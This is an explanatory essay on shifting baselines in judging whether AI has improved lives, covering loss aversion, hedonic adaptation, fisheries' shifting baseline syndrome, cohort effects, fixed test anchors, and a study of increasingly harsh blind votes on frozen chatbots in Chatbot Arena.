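# Shifting baselines in judging whether AI has made people better off

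## What a baseline is and the four ways it can move

A baseline is the state with which someone compares the present to judge whether things have got better or worse. A doctor compares a patient's weight with last year's, and an economist compares this year's wages with those of 1990. A baseline shifts when people change what they compare with between judgements, so that they judge the same facts differently or different states the same. Psychologists, economists and fisheries scientists have all encountered this problem. It now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI entered ordinary life within a few years, and the people who judge its effects have been changing along with it. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the week before their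 May 2026 survey. The figure was 52% in early 2025.

Suppose one of those users runs a small bakery and says AI has made her life better. Her monthly accounts used to take a weekend, and with a chatbot's help they take an evening. Nobody can check her claim until she says what she is comparing her life with. It may be her own past, say the year 2022. It may be the life she would be leading today without the chatbot, which is different from her past because by now she might have hired a bookkeeper or bought ordinary accounting software. Economists call this the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the thing being evaluated. Or she may be comparing her life with what she had expected of AI, or with the lives of other bakers, who may all have chatbots too. She can be better off by one of these baselines and worse off by another.

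Survey answers depend on such baselines, mostly unstated. Rainie and Anderson report that most people reacted positively to their own use of AI. Their reasons included that chatbots had inspired them to create something better than they would have made alone, or had given better advice than family or friends might have. The baseline is the person's own unaided work in the first case and advice from family or friends in the second. Yet 69% of adults in the same survey expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, which compares the future with the present. Questions about AI in general leave the baseline open. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned,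 and 37% chose the middle answer. The wording changed the percentages a good deal, but no wording of that sort can show what each respondent was comparing AI with.

### Gains and losses from a reference point

People also feel gains and losses, and for that they use a more personal yardstick. A *reference point* is the level that a person takes as normal, from which she feels gains and losses. An analyst can choose a baseline, write it down and leave it alone. A reference point belongs to a person and changes as she does. It is central to prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In a simplified form, with x for a person's circumstances and r for her reference point, the value v that she feels is:

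v = x − r, if x is at or above r

v = λ(x − r), if x is below r

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and λ (lambda) is the ratio of the two weights. If λ is 2, a rise of 10 above the reference point feels like +10 and a fall of 10 below it feels like −20.

The figure of 2 comes from experiments with bets. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 subjects judge coin-flip gambles with a fixed possible loss and a varying possible win. To accept a possible loss of $25, the median subject wanted a possible win of $61. For a loss of $100 the win had to be $202, and for $150 it had to be $280. Across all the choices, the median λ was 2.25. They also found that the value function curves slightly, so each further dollar adds a little less than the one before. The straight lines above leave out this curve.

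The original estimate of λ came from only 25 people choosing among hypothetical bets, but later work has mostly supported it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. A Healthcare Economist blog post, *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), lists two older meta-analyses with lower figures. One, of 17 studies of gambles, put λ at 1.31, and the other, of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, put it between 1.49 and 1.73. A λ of 2 is therefore a reasonable round number for worked examples, though perhaps too high for everyday goods.

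### How the reference point moves

The value function does not determine where r comes from. The American psychologist Harry Helson had proposed an answer before prospect theory existed. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (2018) traces it to his work on colour vision, from which it passed into the study of behaviour and eventually into economics. Helson's adaptation-level theory, which he set out in full in a 1964 book, holds that a stimulus feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant when it matches the average of the stimuli a person has met in the past. How she feels about the present stimulus depends on its distance from that average.

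A plain average has an awkward feature, which Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, point out: a fancy dinner last year weighs as much as one last week. Modellers therefore often use a rule that lets old experience fade:

r(t+1) = r(t) + a(x(t) − r(t))

In each period, the reference point moves some fraction *a* of the way toward present circumstances. If *a* is 0 it never moves, and if *a* is 1 it catches up in one period. Frederick and Loewenstein give an example with *a* at 0.5. Someone used to three units a day of something good, such as sales or hours of sunshine, receives five on Tuesday, twelve on Wednesday, four on Thursday and five on Friday. Tuesday feels good and Friday feels bad, though both days brought five units.

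Suppose the baker's circumstances rise from 50 to 60 on some scale when she starts using the chatbot, and stay there.

| Period | Circumstances (x) | Reference point (r) | Felt gain (x − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 58.75 | 1.25 |

The felt gain halves each time, and soon she would hardly mention it, though her accounts still take one evening. This return of feelings toward their earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances is called *hedonic adaptation*. In a 1971 paper, the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell concluded that people who keep improving their lives keep returning to about the same level of happiness, an idea usually called the hedonic treadmill. They described pleasure as a goal as "an ever-receding illusion" (quoted in Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic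 Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*). They also argued that the reference point depends largely on other people, so a salary above last year's can still disappoint someone whose co-workers earn more.

If the chatbot keeps improving, so that the baker's circumstances rise by 2 in every period instead of jumping once, her felt gain settles at 2 divided by *a*, which is 4, and stays there as long as the improvement continues at that pace. If the pace drops to 1 per period, her felt gain gradually falls to 2, and she may report that the product has got worse even though it was still improving.

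Suppose instead that she has long since adjusted to the single jump to 60 when the chatbot disappears. Her circumstances fall back to 50, where she started, but her reference point is 60, so she feels −20, then −10, then −5, and so on. Over time, her felt gains from having the tool add up to about 20, and her felt losses after its withdrawal add up to about 40. Judged by the sum of her feelings, she would have been better off never having had it, even though her circumstances were never worse than before she began.

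*Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), where SWB stands for subjective well-being, recounts that psychologists' dominant view for decades was that circumstances make little lasting difference. Frederick and Loewenstein's review found more mixed evidence. Prisoners mostly adapted to prison after a hard start. Paraplegic and quadriplegic accident victims rated their happiness at 2.96 on a five-point scale within a year of the accident, which many readers have taken as proof of remarkable adaptation. Noise, however, bothered people as much or more over time. Residents near a new highway were as irritated sixteen months after it opened as they had been at four months, and the share who thought they would never adjust rose from 30% to 52%. First-year students minded dormitory noise more at the end of the year than in its first weeks. So *a* is not constant across a person's life. It may also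 depend on the direction of the change, since some researchers think people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations. That would make the baker's felt losses last longer than the sums above suggest.

People adapt to what they expect as well as to what they have had. Prisoners often find the last stretch of a sentence the hardest, presumably because they have begun to compare prison with freedom. Similarly, a user who has read about next year's AI model may judge this year's against it. A person can also have more than one reference point at once. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine an employee who earned $20,000 for six years and $50,000 for two, and who now earns $40,000. She is probably pleased with her salary on some days and unhappy with it on others. Some things are also pleasant without any comparison, as an average pizza is. Frederick and Loewenstein would represent this by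 adding a constant to the formula, large for pizza and small for exam marks. It is not obvious whether an evening free of bookkeeping is pleasant mostly in itself, like pizza, or mostly by comparison, like an exam mark.

### Four kinds of drift

The only movement described so far is in the reference point. Three other kinds of movement can also lead to a wrong judgment about AI, and researchers in different fields have encountered them separately. The four labels below are not standard terms.

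*Reference drift* happens when a person's reference point moves with experience, so that she later judges the same thing differently. Someone who moves from a cramped flat to one with a spare room delights in the room for a month, and a year later thinks the new flat is ordinary. Drift hides gains like this one, and it also hides losses, since a tenant can get used to damp. People who have adapted still care about further changes, sometimes more than before. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example, a prisoner in a seven-foot cell is at first too miserable to care about a nine-foot one, but wants the extra two feet very much once seven feet has become normal. Similarly, a user who no longer feels grateful for a chatbot may be quick to notice when it gets slightly worse.

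*Scale drift* is a change in what a survey answer means. A man rates a toothache 8 out of 10. After having a kidney stone, he rates an equally painful toothache 5. Frederick and Loewenstein call this problem scale norming. Critics of Helson had raised it earlier, objecting that people who call the same weight "very heavy" among light ones and "very light" among heavy ones have probably changed the label rather than the sensation.

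It is hard to tell from people's answers alone whether their feelings have changed or only the labels they use for them. One study that Frederick and Loewenstein describe tried to get around this by having injured veterans hold a finger in hot water. Those with more severe past injuries took 10.1 seconds to call it painful, against 4.7 for the others, and kept the finger in for 58 seconds against 27. They may have felt less pain, but Frederick and Loewenstein concede that they may only have had stricter ideas about how much pain a person should put up with. The same ambiguity applies to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average reported happiness has not risen with national income over the long run.

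*Comparison drift* is a change in the "without AI" condition itself, because skills, habits or institutions have changed, or because different people are now willing to go without AI. Satellite navigation offers a parallel. Suppose a driver new to a city needs 30 minutes for a trip with navigation and 35 without. After five years of relying on it, she has never learned the streets and has no map in the car, so the trip without navigation takes her 45 minutes. A careful experimenter would now measure a benefit of 15 minutes instead of 5, though the device has not changed. Both figures are correct. The 5 minutes is what she gained by adopting navigation, and the 15 is what she would lose by switching it off today. Treating the 15 minutes as her gain from navigation counts her reduced ability to manage without it as a benefit. The measured benefit can also shrink, when people learn from a tool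 and do better without it than they once did.

*Generational drift* is the movement of a society's baseline as people who remember the earlier state are replaced by people who do not. It can happen without any individual changing their mind. Few people who have always had a washing machine think of it as a blessing, though someone who once scrubbed sheets by hand might. The best-known description of this drift concerns a loss rather than a gain. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote of a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation takes the fish stocks of its own youth as natural.

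Reference drift and scale drift are changes in the person judging, while the flat or the toothache stays the same. Comparison drift and generational drift are changes in what the person compares with, as when unaided drivers become slower or no one alive remembers scrubbing sheets by hand. Researchers can detect drift in the judges by asking the same people to rate an unchanged item again, but this cannot restore a skill that has decayed or recover conditions that no one alive has seen.

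Drift in the judge also raises a difficulty that better measurement may not remove. After a year the baker's accounts still take one evening, but she no longer feels that AI improved her life. Kahneman once proposed that in such cases the standard rises while the benefit stays. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) he called this an aspiration treadmill. Californians, for example, might be happier than other Americans but no more satisfied, because they ask more of life, and satisfaction surveys would then understate what good circumstances do for people. His own team tried to demonstrate the idea and failed, but the possibility is still real. On that view the baker's answer is a measurement error, to be corrected by counting her free weekends. Someone who thinks a better life is one that feels better will reply that her weekends now feel the way they always did, so there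 is nothing left to correct. The same dispute over whether the gain has gone, or only the feeling of it, arises with programmers who no longer care to work without AI and lonely people who have grown used to a chatbot's company.

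## Fishers' memories and how to test for generational drift

In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly argued that his fellow fisheries scientists measured losses from the stocks they found at the start of their careers. By the time the next generation arrived, the stocks had shrunk, and the newcomers took the smaller stocks as normal. Suppose a bay holds 90 tonnes of fish when one scientist starts work, 60 when she retires and her successor takes over, and 40 when the successor retires. Each scientist reports a loss of a third, although the bay has lost more than half its fish over the two careers.

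Pauly thought scientists should take old stories more seriously. In the 1920s a colleague's grandfather fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets. By the 1990s there were no tuna there. Astronomers use centuries-old sightings of comets and sunspots, but fisheries scientists had no place in their models for accounts like the grandfather's.

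*The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) cites H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official who noticed the pattern in 1903. He studied fishers' answers on whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Opinion changed evenly from the younger men to the older ones, and he took this as a sign of how matters were "drifting".

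### What three generations remembered

Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) measured generational drift in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*. They interviewed 108 fishers in a part of Mexico where fish had declined steeply over about sixty years, and grouped them as young (15 to 30), middle-aged (31 to 54) and old (55 and over). The fishers named species and sites that had become depleted, and described their best ever day's catch of Gulf grouper, a very large fish. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as the young ones, and had caught up to 25 times as many grouper on their best day. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common near the shore, although men who had caught them were still alive.

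Researchers elsewhere have found similar gaps. In *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named 2.5 depleted commercial species on average, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. Every veteran could name at least one bottom-dwelling species that had declined, while 46% of novices thought none had. The clearest case may be from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that older beach-seine fishermen and beginners there both saw few sharks of one species, but 73% of the older men recognised it as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare.

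Part of the gap between young and old fishers would exist even without generational drift. A man who started fishing in 2015 cannot have watched a species collapse in 1975, and a long career gives anyone more chances of a good day, though hardly one 25 times better. The test for drift is whether young fishers know that 1975 was different, and the Brazilian beginners evidently did not.

### Two conditions and two kinds of forgetting

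*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) sets two conditions for diagnosing the syndrome: there must be a documented change in what people are judging, and their perceptions of it must differ with age or experience in a way that fits the change. If records show level catches in a bay for fifty years but its old fishers remember bigger ones, the old fishers are wrong about the past, and there is no decline for the young ones to have missed.

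They also distinguished two ways people lose knowledge of the past. In *generational amnesia*, young people never learn what their elders saw. In *personal amnesia*, people forget what they saw themselves and come to believe that things were always as they are now. If the old have forgotten too, young and old will give the same answers, and a researcher who compares age groups without an independent record will conclude that nothing has drifted.

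Birds make a good test because British birdwatchers have counted them for decades. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, found evidence of the syndrome in the British public's perceptions of birds. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020), older participants had a more accurate sense of how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining and were more likely to support conserving them. A few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

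*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, however, found that environmental managers' experience made no significant difference to their ideas of how common species were, had been at their peak, or ought to be. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. Reading the counts, which most of the public never sees, may protect managers, though the study did not test that explanation.

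Alleway and colleagues accept that people's baselines move but say there is little evidence for a syndrome that would explain why whole groups shift together without noticing. They also warn that hindsight can produce a nostalgic past in which nature was pristine and all human influence was harmful, and that people with a distorted baseline may then treat a recovering species as an invader. Colonisers used the picture of untouched land to justify taking it from the Indigenous people who had looked after it.

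Their objection also applies to AI. The pupils of 2022 already wrote with spell-checkers and searched the web on their phones, and many had recently lost months of school to the pandemic. Treating 2022 as the last natural year because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November means deciding that those earlier changes do not count.

### Declines that people only remember

Old fishers' memories helped correct for shifting baselines in the Gulf of California, but older people's memories of how others used to behave are much less trustworthy.

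*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collects 177 survey questions that pollsters put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. On 84% of the questions a majority saw a decline, and the share who saw one was about the same at the end of the period as at the start. Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran their own surveys, asking Americans to rate on a seven-point scale how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different dates. The average rating was 4.28 for people in 2020, 4.89 for people in the year the respondent turned 20, and 5.20 for people in the year the respondent was born. But in another survey, respondents saw no decline before their own birth, giving 5.13 to the year they were born, 5.14 to twenty years earlier and 5.05 to forty years earlier.

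To check these beliefs, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about how people were behaving at the time, which pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. About 4.5 million Americans had answered them. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers. They considered scale drift, since Los Angeles residents in 1942 and 2022 might both call their traffic "heavy" and mean very different things. They argued that most of the questions concerned particular acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue or being mugged. That is convincing for muggings, but less so for questions such as whether others treated the respondent with respect, because people's idea of respect can change.

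Their explanation is that people hear more bad than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than it is and the past looks better. This fits another of their findings, that respondents thought the people they knew personally had become kinder since 2005.

These findings make the fishers' answers harder to interpret. Older respondents reported more total moral decline than younger ones only because they were looking back over more years; the decline they reported per year was the same. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern among fishers, with no sign that the young had experienced a slower rate of loss than the old. The answers alone therefore look similar for the grouper, where the decline was real, and for morality, where it probably was not. For the grouper, there are also naturalists' descriptions and old fishery reports,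 which the same team gathered for a companion paper. Papworth's first condition, independent evidence of a change, is therefore necessary.

Complaints about the young show a similar error. Protzko and Schooler (2019), in *Kids these days*, found that American adults thought children respected their elders less and enjoyed reading less than when the adults were young. The best-read adults were the most inclined to see a decline in reading. To test whether memory was responsible, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 adults an author-recognition test and told them, at random, that they had scored in the top or the bottom 15%. Those told they had done badly remembered enjoying reading less as children, which led them to think slightly better of today's children. So people seem to base their memories of childhood partly on how they see themselves now.

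The effect was small, and Protzko and Schooler did not rule out real declines. The adults were right that reading has declined, though their memories may have been unreliable. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national testing programme in American schools, found that the share of 13-year-olds who said they read for fun almost every day fell from 27% in 2012 to 14% in the 2022–23 school year.

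Attitudes to new technology also depend on what people grew up with. For *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes in 2019 and asked which were corrupting the young. About 73% chose social media, 5% the radio and 1.5% jazz, although earlier generations had worried about both. People who had not grown up with an item were 56% more likely to call it corrupting than people who had. For social media, the shares were 74% among people who had not grown up with it and 66% among those who had.

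This finding has two possible explanations. Adults may be alarmed by whatever is unfamiliar, in which case today's worries about children and chatbots will fade, and should. Or people who grew up with something harmful may have stopped noticing the harm, in which case their calm is an example of generational drift. The survey did not measure harm, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Most adults in 2026 grew up without chatbots and most future adults will have grown up with them, so opinion will probably soften whether or not chatbots are good for children.

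### Age, period and cohort

Even with an objective measure, comparing old and young people in a single survey cannot show generational drift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2026 researchers ask adults to write a letter without AI, and the 60-year-olds score 70 on average while the 20-year-olds score 50. The gap could be an effect of age, because people write better with practice, or of cohort (people born at about the same time), because the 20-year-olds finished school with chatbots available. The survey cannot separate the two effects, because everyone who is 20 in 2026 was born around 2006.

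A second survey helps less than one might hope. Suppose that in 2046 the 20-year-olds score 40, the 40-year-olds 50 and the 60-year-olds 60. Perhaps each birth year writes half a point worse than the one before it, and nobody changes with age. Or perhaps everyone gains half a point with every year of age, while something about the times lowers all scores by half a point a year. Researchers call this last kind of influence a period effect. Both stories fit every number exactly, and so do many mixtures of them, because the three quantities are tied together:

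birth year = survey year − age

If we add some amount k to the yearly effect of age, subtract k from the effect of survey year and add k to the effect of birth year, the predictions stay the same, so more surveys cannot show which set of effects is right. Researchers need outside knowledge, or a sudden difference between people born just before and just after some date, which a steady trend in age or survey year could not produce. AI is unlikely to produce such a sharp difference, because chatbots reached pupils of every age, and their parents, within a few years.

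Mastroianni and Gilbert make a related distinction between change that happens because the same people change and change that happens because different people take their place. Nearly all change over a day comes from the same people changing, while all change over 200 years comes from replacement. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, so most change in what the public thinks is normal must still come from people changing their own minds. Newcomers arrive faster in narrower groups. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, later arrivals cast harsher first votes, which is one possible sign of drift between groups of users. Medical trainees who learned with AI may have no experience of working without it to compare with.

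### Robot dogs and the first children raised with AI

The American psychologist Peter Kahn reached a similar idea by interviewing children. In the Down To Earth interview *Environmental amnesia is constricting our intellect*, he said that children in Houston understood air pollution but did not think their city had a problem with it, though Houston was then the most polluted city in the United States. He calls this *environmental generational amnesia*, in which people take the surroundings of their childhood as the norm and measure later damage against it.

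Kahn extended the idea to what he calls technological nature, meaning technologies that simulate or stand in for the natural world. His group watched children play with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The children treated it in some ways as a living being, but their play was less social and less deep than with a real dog, according to the University of Washington's *Humans may be losers if technological nature replaces the real thing* (2009). *The Human Relation With Nature and Technological Nature* describes a laboratory experiment in which people sat by a window with a view of nature, a screen showing the same view live, or a blank wall. After mild stress, heart rates recovered faster by the window than by the wall, and the screen did no better than the wall. Kahn (2011), in *Technological Nature*, sums up his research as a whole more favourably, saying that technological nature is better than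 no nature but not as good as the real thing.

Whether a robot dog is good for a child depends on whether the alternative is a real dog or no dog. Kahn fears that children who have only known the robot will compare it with nothing and be satisfied. His experiments support ranking a real dog above a robot and a robot above nothing, but they do not show that standards have fallen from one generation to the next. Showing that would require asking the same questions of children born at different times. By Papworth's conditions, drift in this case is still a prediction.

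Claims about the first children raised with AI are also mostly predictions. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the TED conference in April 2025 that he hoped today's children would look back on the present with pity because people's lives were so limited. If he is right, generational drift will hide a gain, as it does with washing machines. Others fear that children who have always had help with writing will not know what it is like to write well alone, in which case drift would hide a loss, possibly for the same children.

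### Tests that keep their questions

Teachers and examiners are in roughly the position of Pauly's scientists, because they set the standard against which they judge pupils. A teacher who starts in 2026 will treat her first classes as the norm, and exam grades won't necessarily correct her. England's exam regulator sets grade boundaries for the GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, partly to keep results in line with those predicted from each year group's earlier attainment. If teenagers everywhere got slightly worse at writing between that earlier assessment and their GCSEs, their grades might not show it.

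England has a separate check for this reason. Since 2017 a sample of pupils has sat the National Reference Test in English and maths shortly before their GCSEs. The questions stay largely the same each year, and the administrators keep them secret, so teachers cannot prepare classes for them. In the United States, NAEP's long-term trend assessment has tested reading since 1971 and maths since 1973 with largely unchanged content. Repeated questions like these are called anchors. Because they stay the same, any change in results must have another cause. Testing the unaided work of pupils of one fixed age also removes the effect of age from the comparison, but it cannot separate the effects of cohort and period.

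American 13-year-olds took the long-term trend tests in the autumn of 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared. Their average maths score was 271, down from 280 three years earlier and 285 in 2012. Their average reading score was 256, down from 260 and 263. Chatbots can't have caused any of that fall, but someone who remembered the pupils of 2012 and met the pupils of 2026 might easily blame AI for all of it.

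Neither series can yet have results for teenagers who have had chatbots throughout their schooling. A child who turned six in the month ChatGPT came out will turn 13 in November 2029 and could sit England's test in early 2033. Until then, the pupils tested will have first encountered chatbots partway through school, and will also have gone through the pandemic. A fall in their scores would meet Papworth's first condition, a documented change. To attribute the fall to AI, researchers would have to compare pupils of the same age and year who had used AI to different degrees, ideally because schools had assigned it at random.

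The other condition concerns perceptions, which school tests do not measure. Researchers could copy the bird studies by asking teachers of different ages how well 13-year-olds read in 2012 and comparing their guesses with the recorded scores. If younger teachers guessed too low and older ones guessed about right, that would be generational drift. If the older ones guessed too high, they would be making the mistake that Mastroianni and Gilbert found in judgments about morality.

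Fisheries scientists could sometimes recover a baseline afterwards. Alleway and colleagues report that researchers reconstructed snapper catches off eastern Australia from up to sixty years before the official assessment began, and that managers moved the starting point of their model back. But nobody can reconstruct the answers of pupils who never sat a test. The long-term American test series has no results for 17-year-olds after 2012, because the pandemic stopped the 2020 round and the Department of Education cancelled the one planned for 2025.

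## Chatbots that stayed the same and were judged more harshly

People have complained that chatbots are getting worse for almost as long as chatbots have been popular. In 2023 so many users thought OpenAI had weakened GPT-4, then its best model, that Peter Welinder, one of the company's vice-presidents, publicly denied it, writing that each new version was smarter than the one before, according to DW. Users later made the same complaint about Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic also denied it. *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, an article in The Decoder, suggests that users get used to what a chatbot can do and come to expect too much of it. If so, the complaints are a case of reference drift, and the chatbots may be as good as they ever were.

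Chatbots do change, however, which makes such complaints hard to settle. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that they behaved differently. One test asked whether various numbers were prime, but all the numbers used were prime. A model that calls every number prime gets full marks on that test and one that calls every number non-prime gets zero, though neither can tell the two apart. According to *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added non-primes and obtained far better performance, so the models' behavior had changed without necessarily any loss of ability. OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick said at the time that the models in the company's API, which gives programmers direct access to them, did not change without notice. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *The API does not just change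 without us telling you* that this statement did not cover ChatGPT itself.

In the spring of 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse, and they were right. A senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude had "regressed to the point it cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that users had merely grown used to something that once felt magical. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to be brief had made its code worse. Willison (2026) noted that the models themselves were not to blame. Anthropic's staff had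 at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

To tell whether chatbots have gotten worse or users have gotten stricter, researchers need a chatbot that stays the same for a long time while people keep judging it without knowing which chatbot it is.

### Blind votes on frozen models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such judgments in the records of Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models side by side. They then vote that one answer is better, that the two tie, or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it.

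Many of the models were frozen: some were dated versions that companies publish as unchanging, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, and others were models whose files anyone can download. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 names that might refer to a changing model, which left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of frozen models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

They describe a vote with a simple model. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities qA and qB, and she has a bar r, the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" if

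max(qA, qB) < r

which means that even the better answer falls short of her bar. Otherwise she prefers the better one. Suppose the answers have qualities 5 and 7. If her bar is at 6, she votes for the second answer. If her bar has risen to 8 by the following year, she rejects both, although she still thinks the second is better.

A vote for one answer over the other is a relative judgment, which a user can make by comparing the two, while a vote against both is an absolute judgment, because it depends on a standard she has in mind. Chen and colleagues expected the absolute judgments to drift and the relative ones to hold steady, because under Helson's adaptation-level theory, a standard formed from past experience should rise as people use better models.

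To measure the drift, they fitted an equation of this form to the votes:

chance of "both are bad" = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own constant α, called a fixed effect, which accounts for everything about the two models that stays the same over time, including how often their answers disappoint. The slope β therefore depends only on how verdicts on the same pair change over time.

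An invented example shows why the constants matter. Voters reject both answers from a weak pair of models 20% of the time in the first year and 28% in the second. For a strong pair, the rate rises from 10% to 18%. The weak pair gets 90% of the votes in the first year, and the strong pair gets 90% in the second. The overall share of rejections is 19% in both years, so a reader who saw only the totals would miss that voters had become 8 percentage points harsher on each pair.

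Across Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved a lot. A model picked at random from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month, counting a tie as half a win.

Within the same pair of frozen models, the share of rejections rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share was 17.1%. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed in use for only about two months, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones.

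Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, so their rejection rates can be compared directly, without an equation. The rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. If each pair's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all fourteen would have risen about once in 16,000 tries. The pairs were not fully independent, because some models and voters appear in more than one, but the overlap would have to be large to make the result unremarkable.

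Almost all the extra rejections came from votes that would once have gone to one of the two answers, and ties hardly changed. When voters still picked a winner, they chose the stronger model, as judged by its record against all opponents, about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month. Over those seven and a half months, the data are consistent with a change of up to about 2 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, or if the stronger models had been getting worse, the stronger model's share should have fallen towards half.

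The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months of data in 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. From December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below where it began. Relative judgments were therefore steady only for about the last nine months of the data, which contain most of the votes.

### Other reasons for the harsher votes

Even with the models fixed, voters might reject more answers because they ask harder questions, a company runs the same model with different settings, the website has changed, or different people are voting. Chen and colleagues tested the first three explanations by repeating the estimate in 28 ways, and found a rise every time. They then examined the voters separately.

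| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for features of the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 |
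| Same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Changes in the prompts are the hardest of these explanations to rule out. The public records contain no text, only features such as language, length and seven difficulty tags that another AI model assigned afterwards. If a trick question that defeats older models spread on social media and visitors started typing it into Arena, the tagging model might well label it easy. Chen and colleagues calculated that, under a common assumption, unmeasured features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. But the measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, and if all features of the prompts together could explain 10%, the 36 would fall to 2.7. Even then, if unmeasured features mattered as much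 as measured ones, a rise of about 1 point a month would remain.

Settings matter too. In the Claude Code episode, the product that programmers used became worse even though Anthropic's API was unaffected. Chen and colleagues had no record of the settings, so they checked the length of answers, which a new instruction or limit would often change. Only eight of the 40 models they checked passed a strict test of stability. Answers from Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose files never changed, grew almost 6% longer each month. Rejections still rose clearly among the eight stable models, though by less. This check would miss a change that made answers worse without altering their length.

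Arena's programmers made 56 changes to the page where people vote. The rise continued between changes, and the jumps at the eleven biggest changes were no larger on average than the jumps on arbitrary dates. On 7 August 2024, in the last week of the data, rejections rose by about 9 points just as daily votes surged, and this jump has no good explanation. Leaving that week out lowers the main estimate from 1.71 to 1.56.

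If enthusiasts voted early and sceptics late, rejections could rise without anyone changing their mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues compared votes by the same person at different times. In 3,437 cases, the same person had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. These voters became harsher by 2.30 points a month, though the estimate is rough because there are so few cases. Newcomers also started out harsher. A voter's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" in August 2024 than in May 2023. Most of the later newcomers had presumably used chatbots elsewhere before they arrived.

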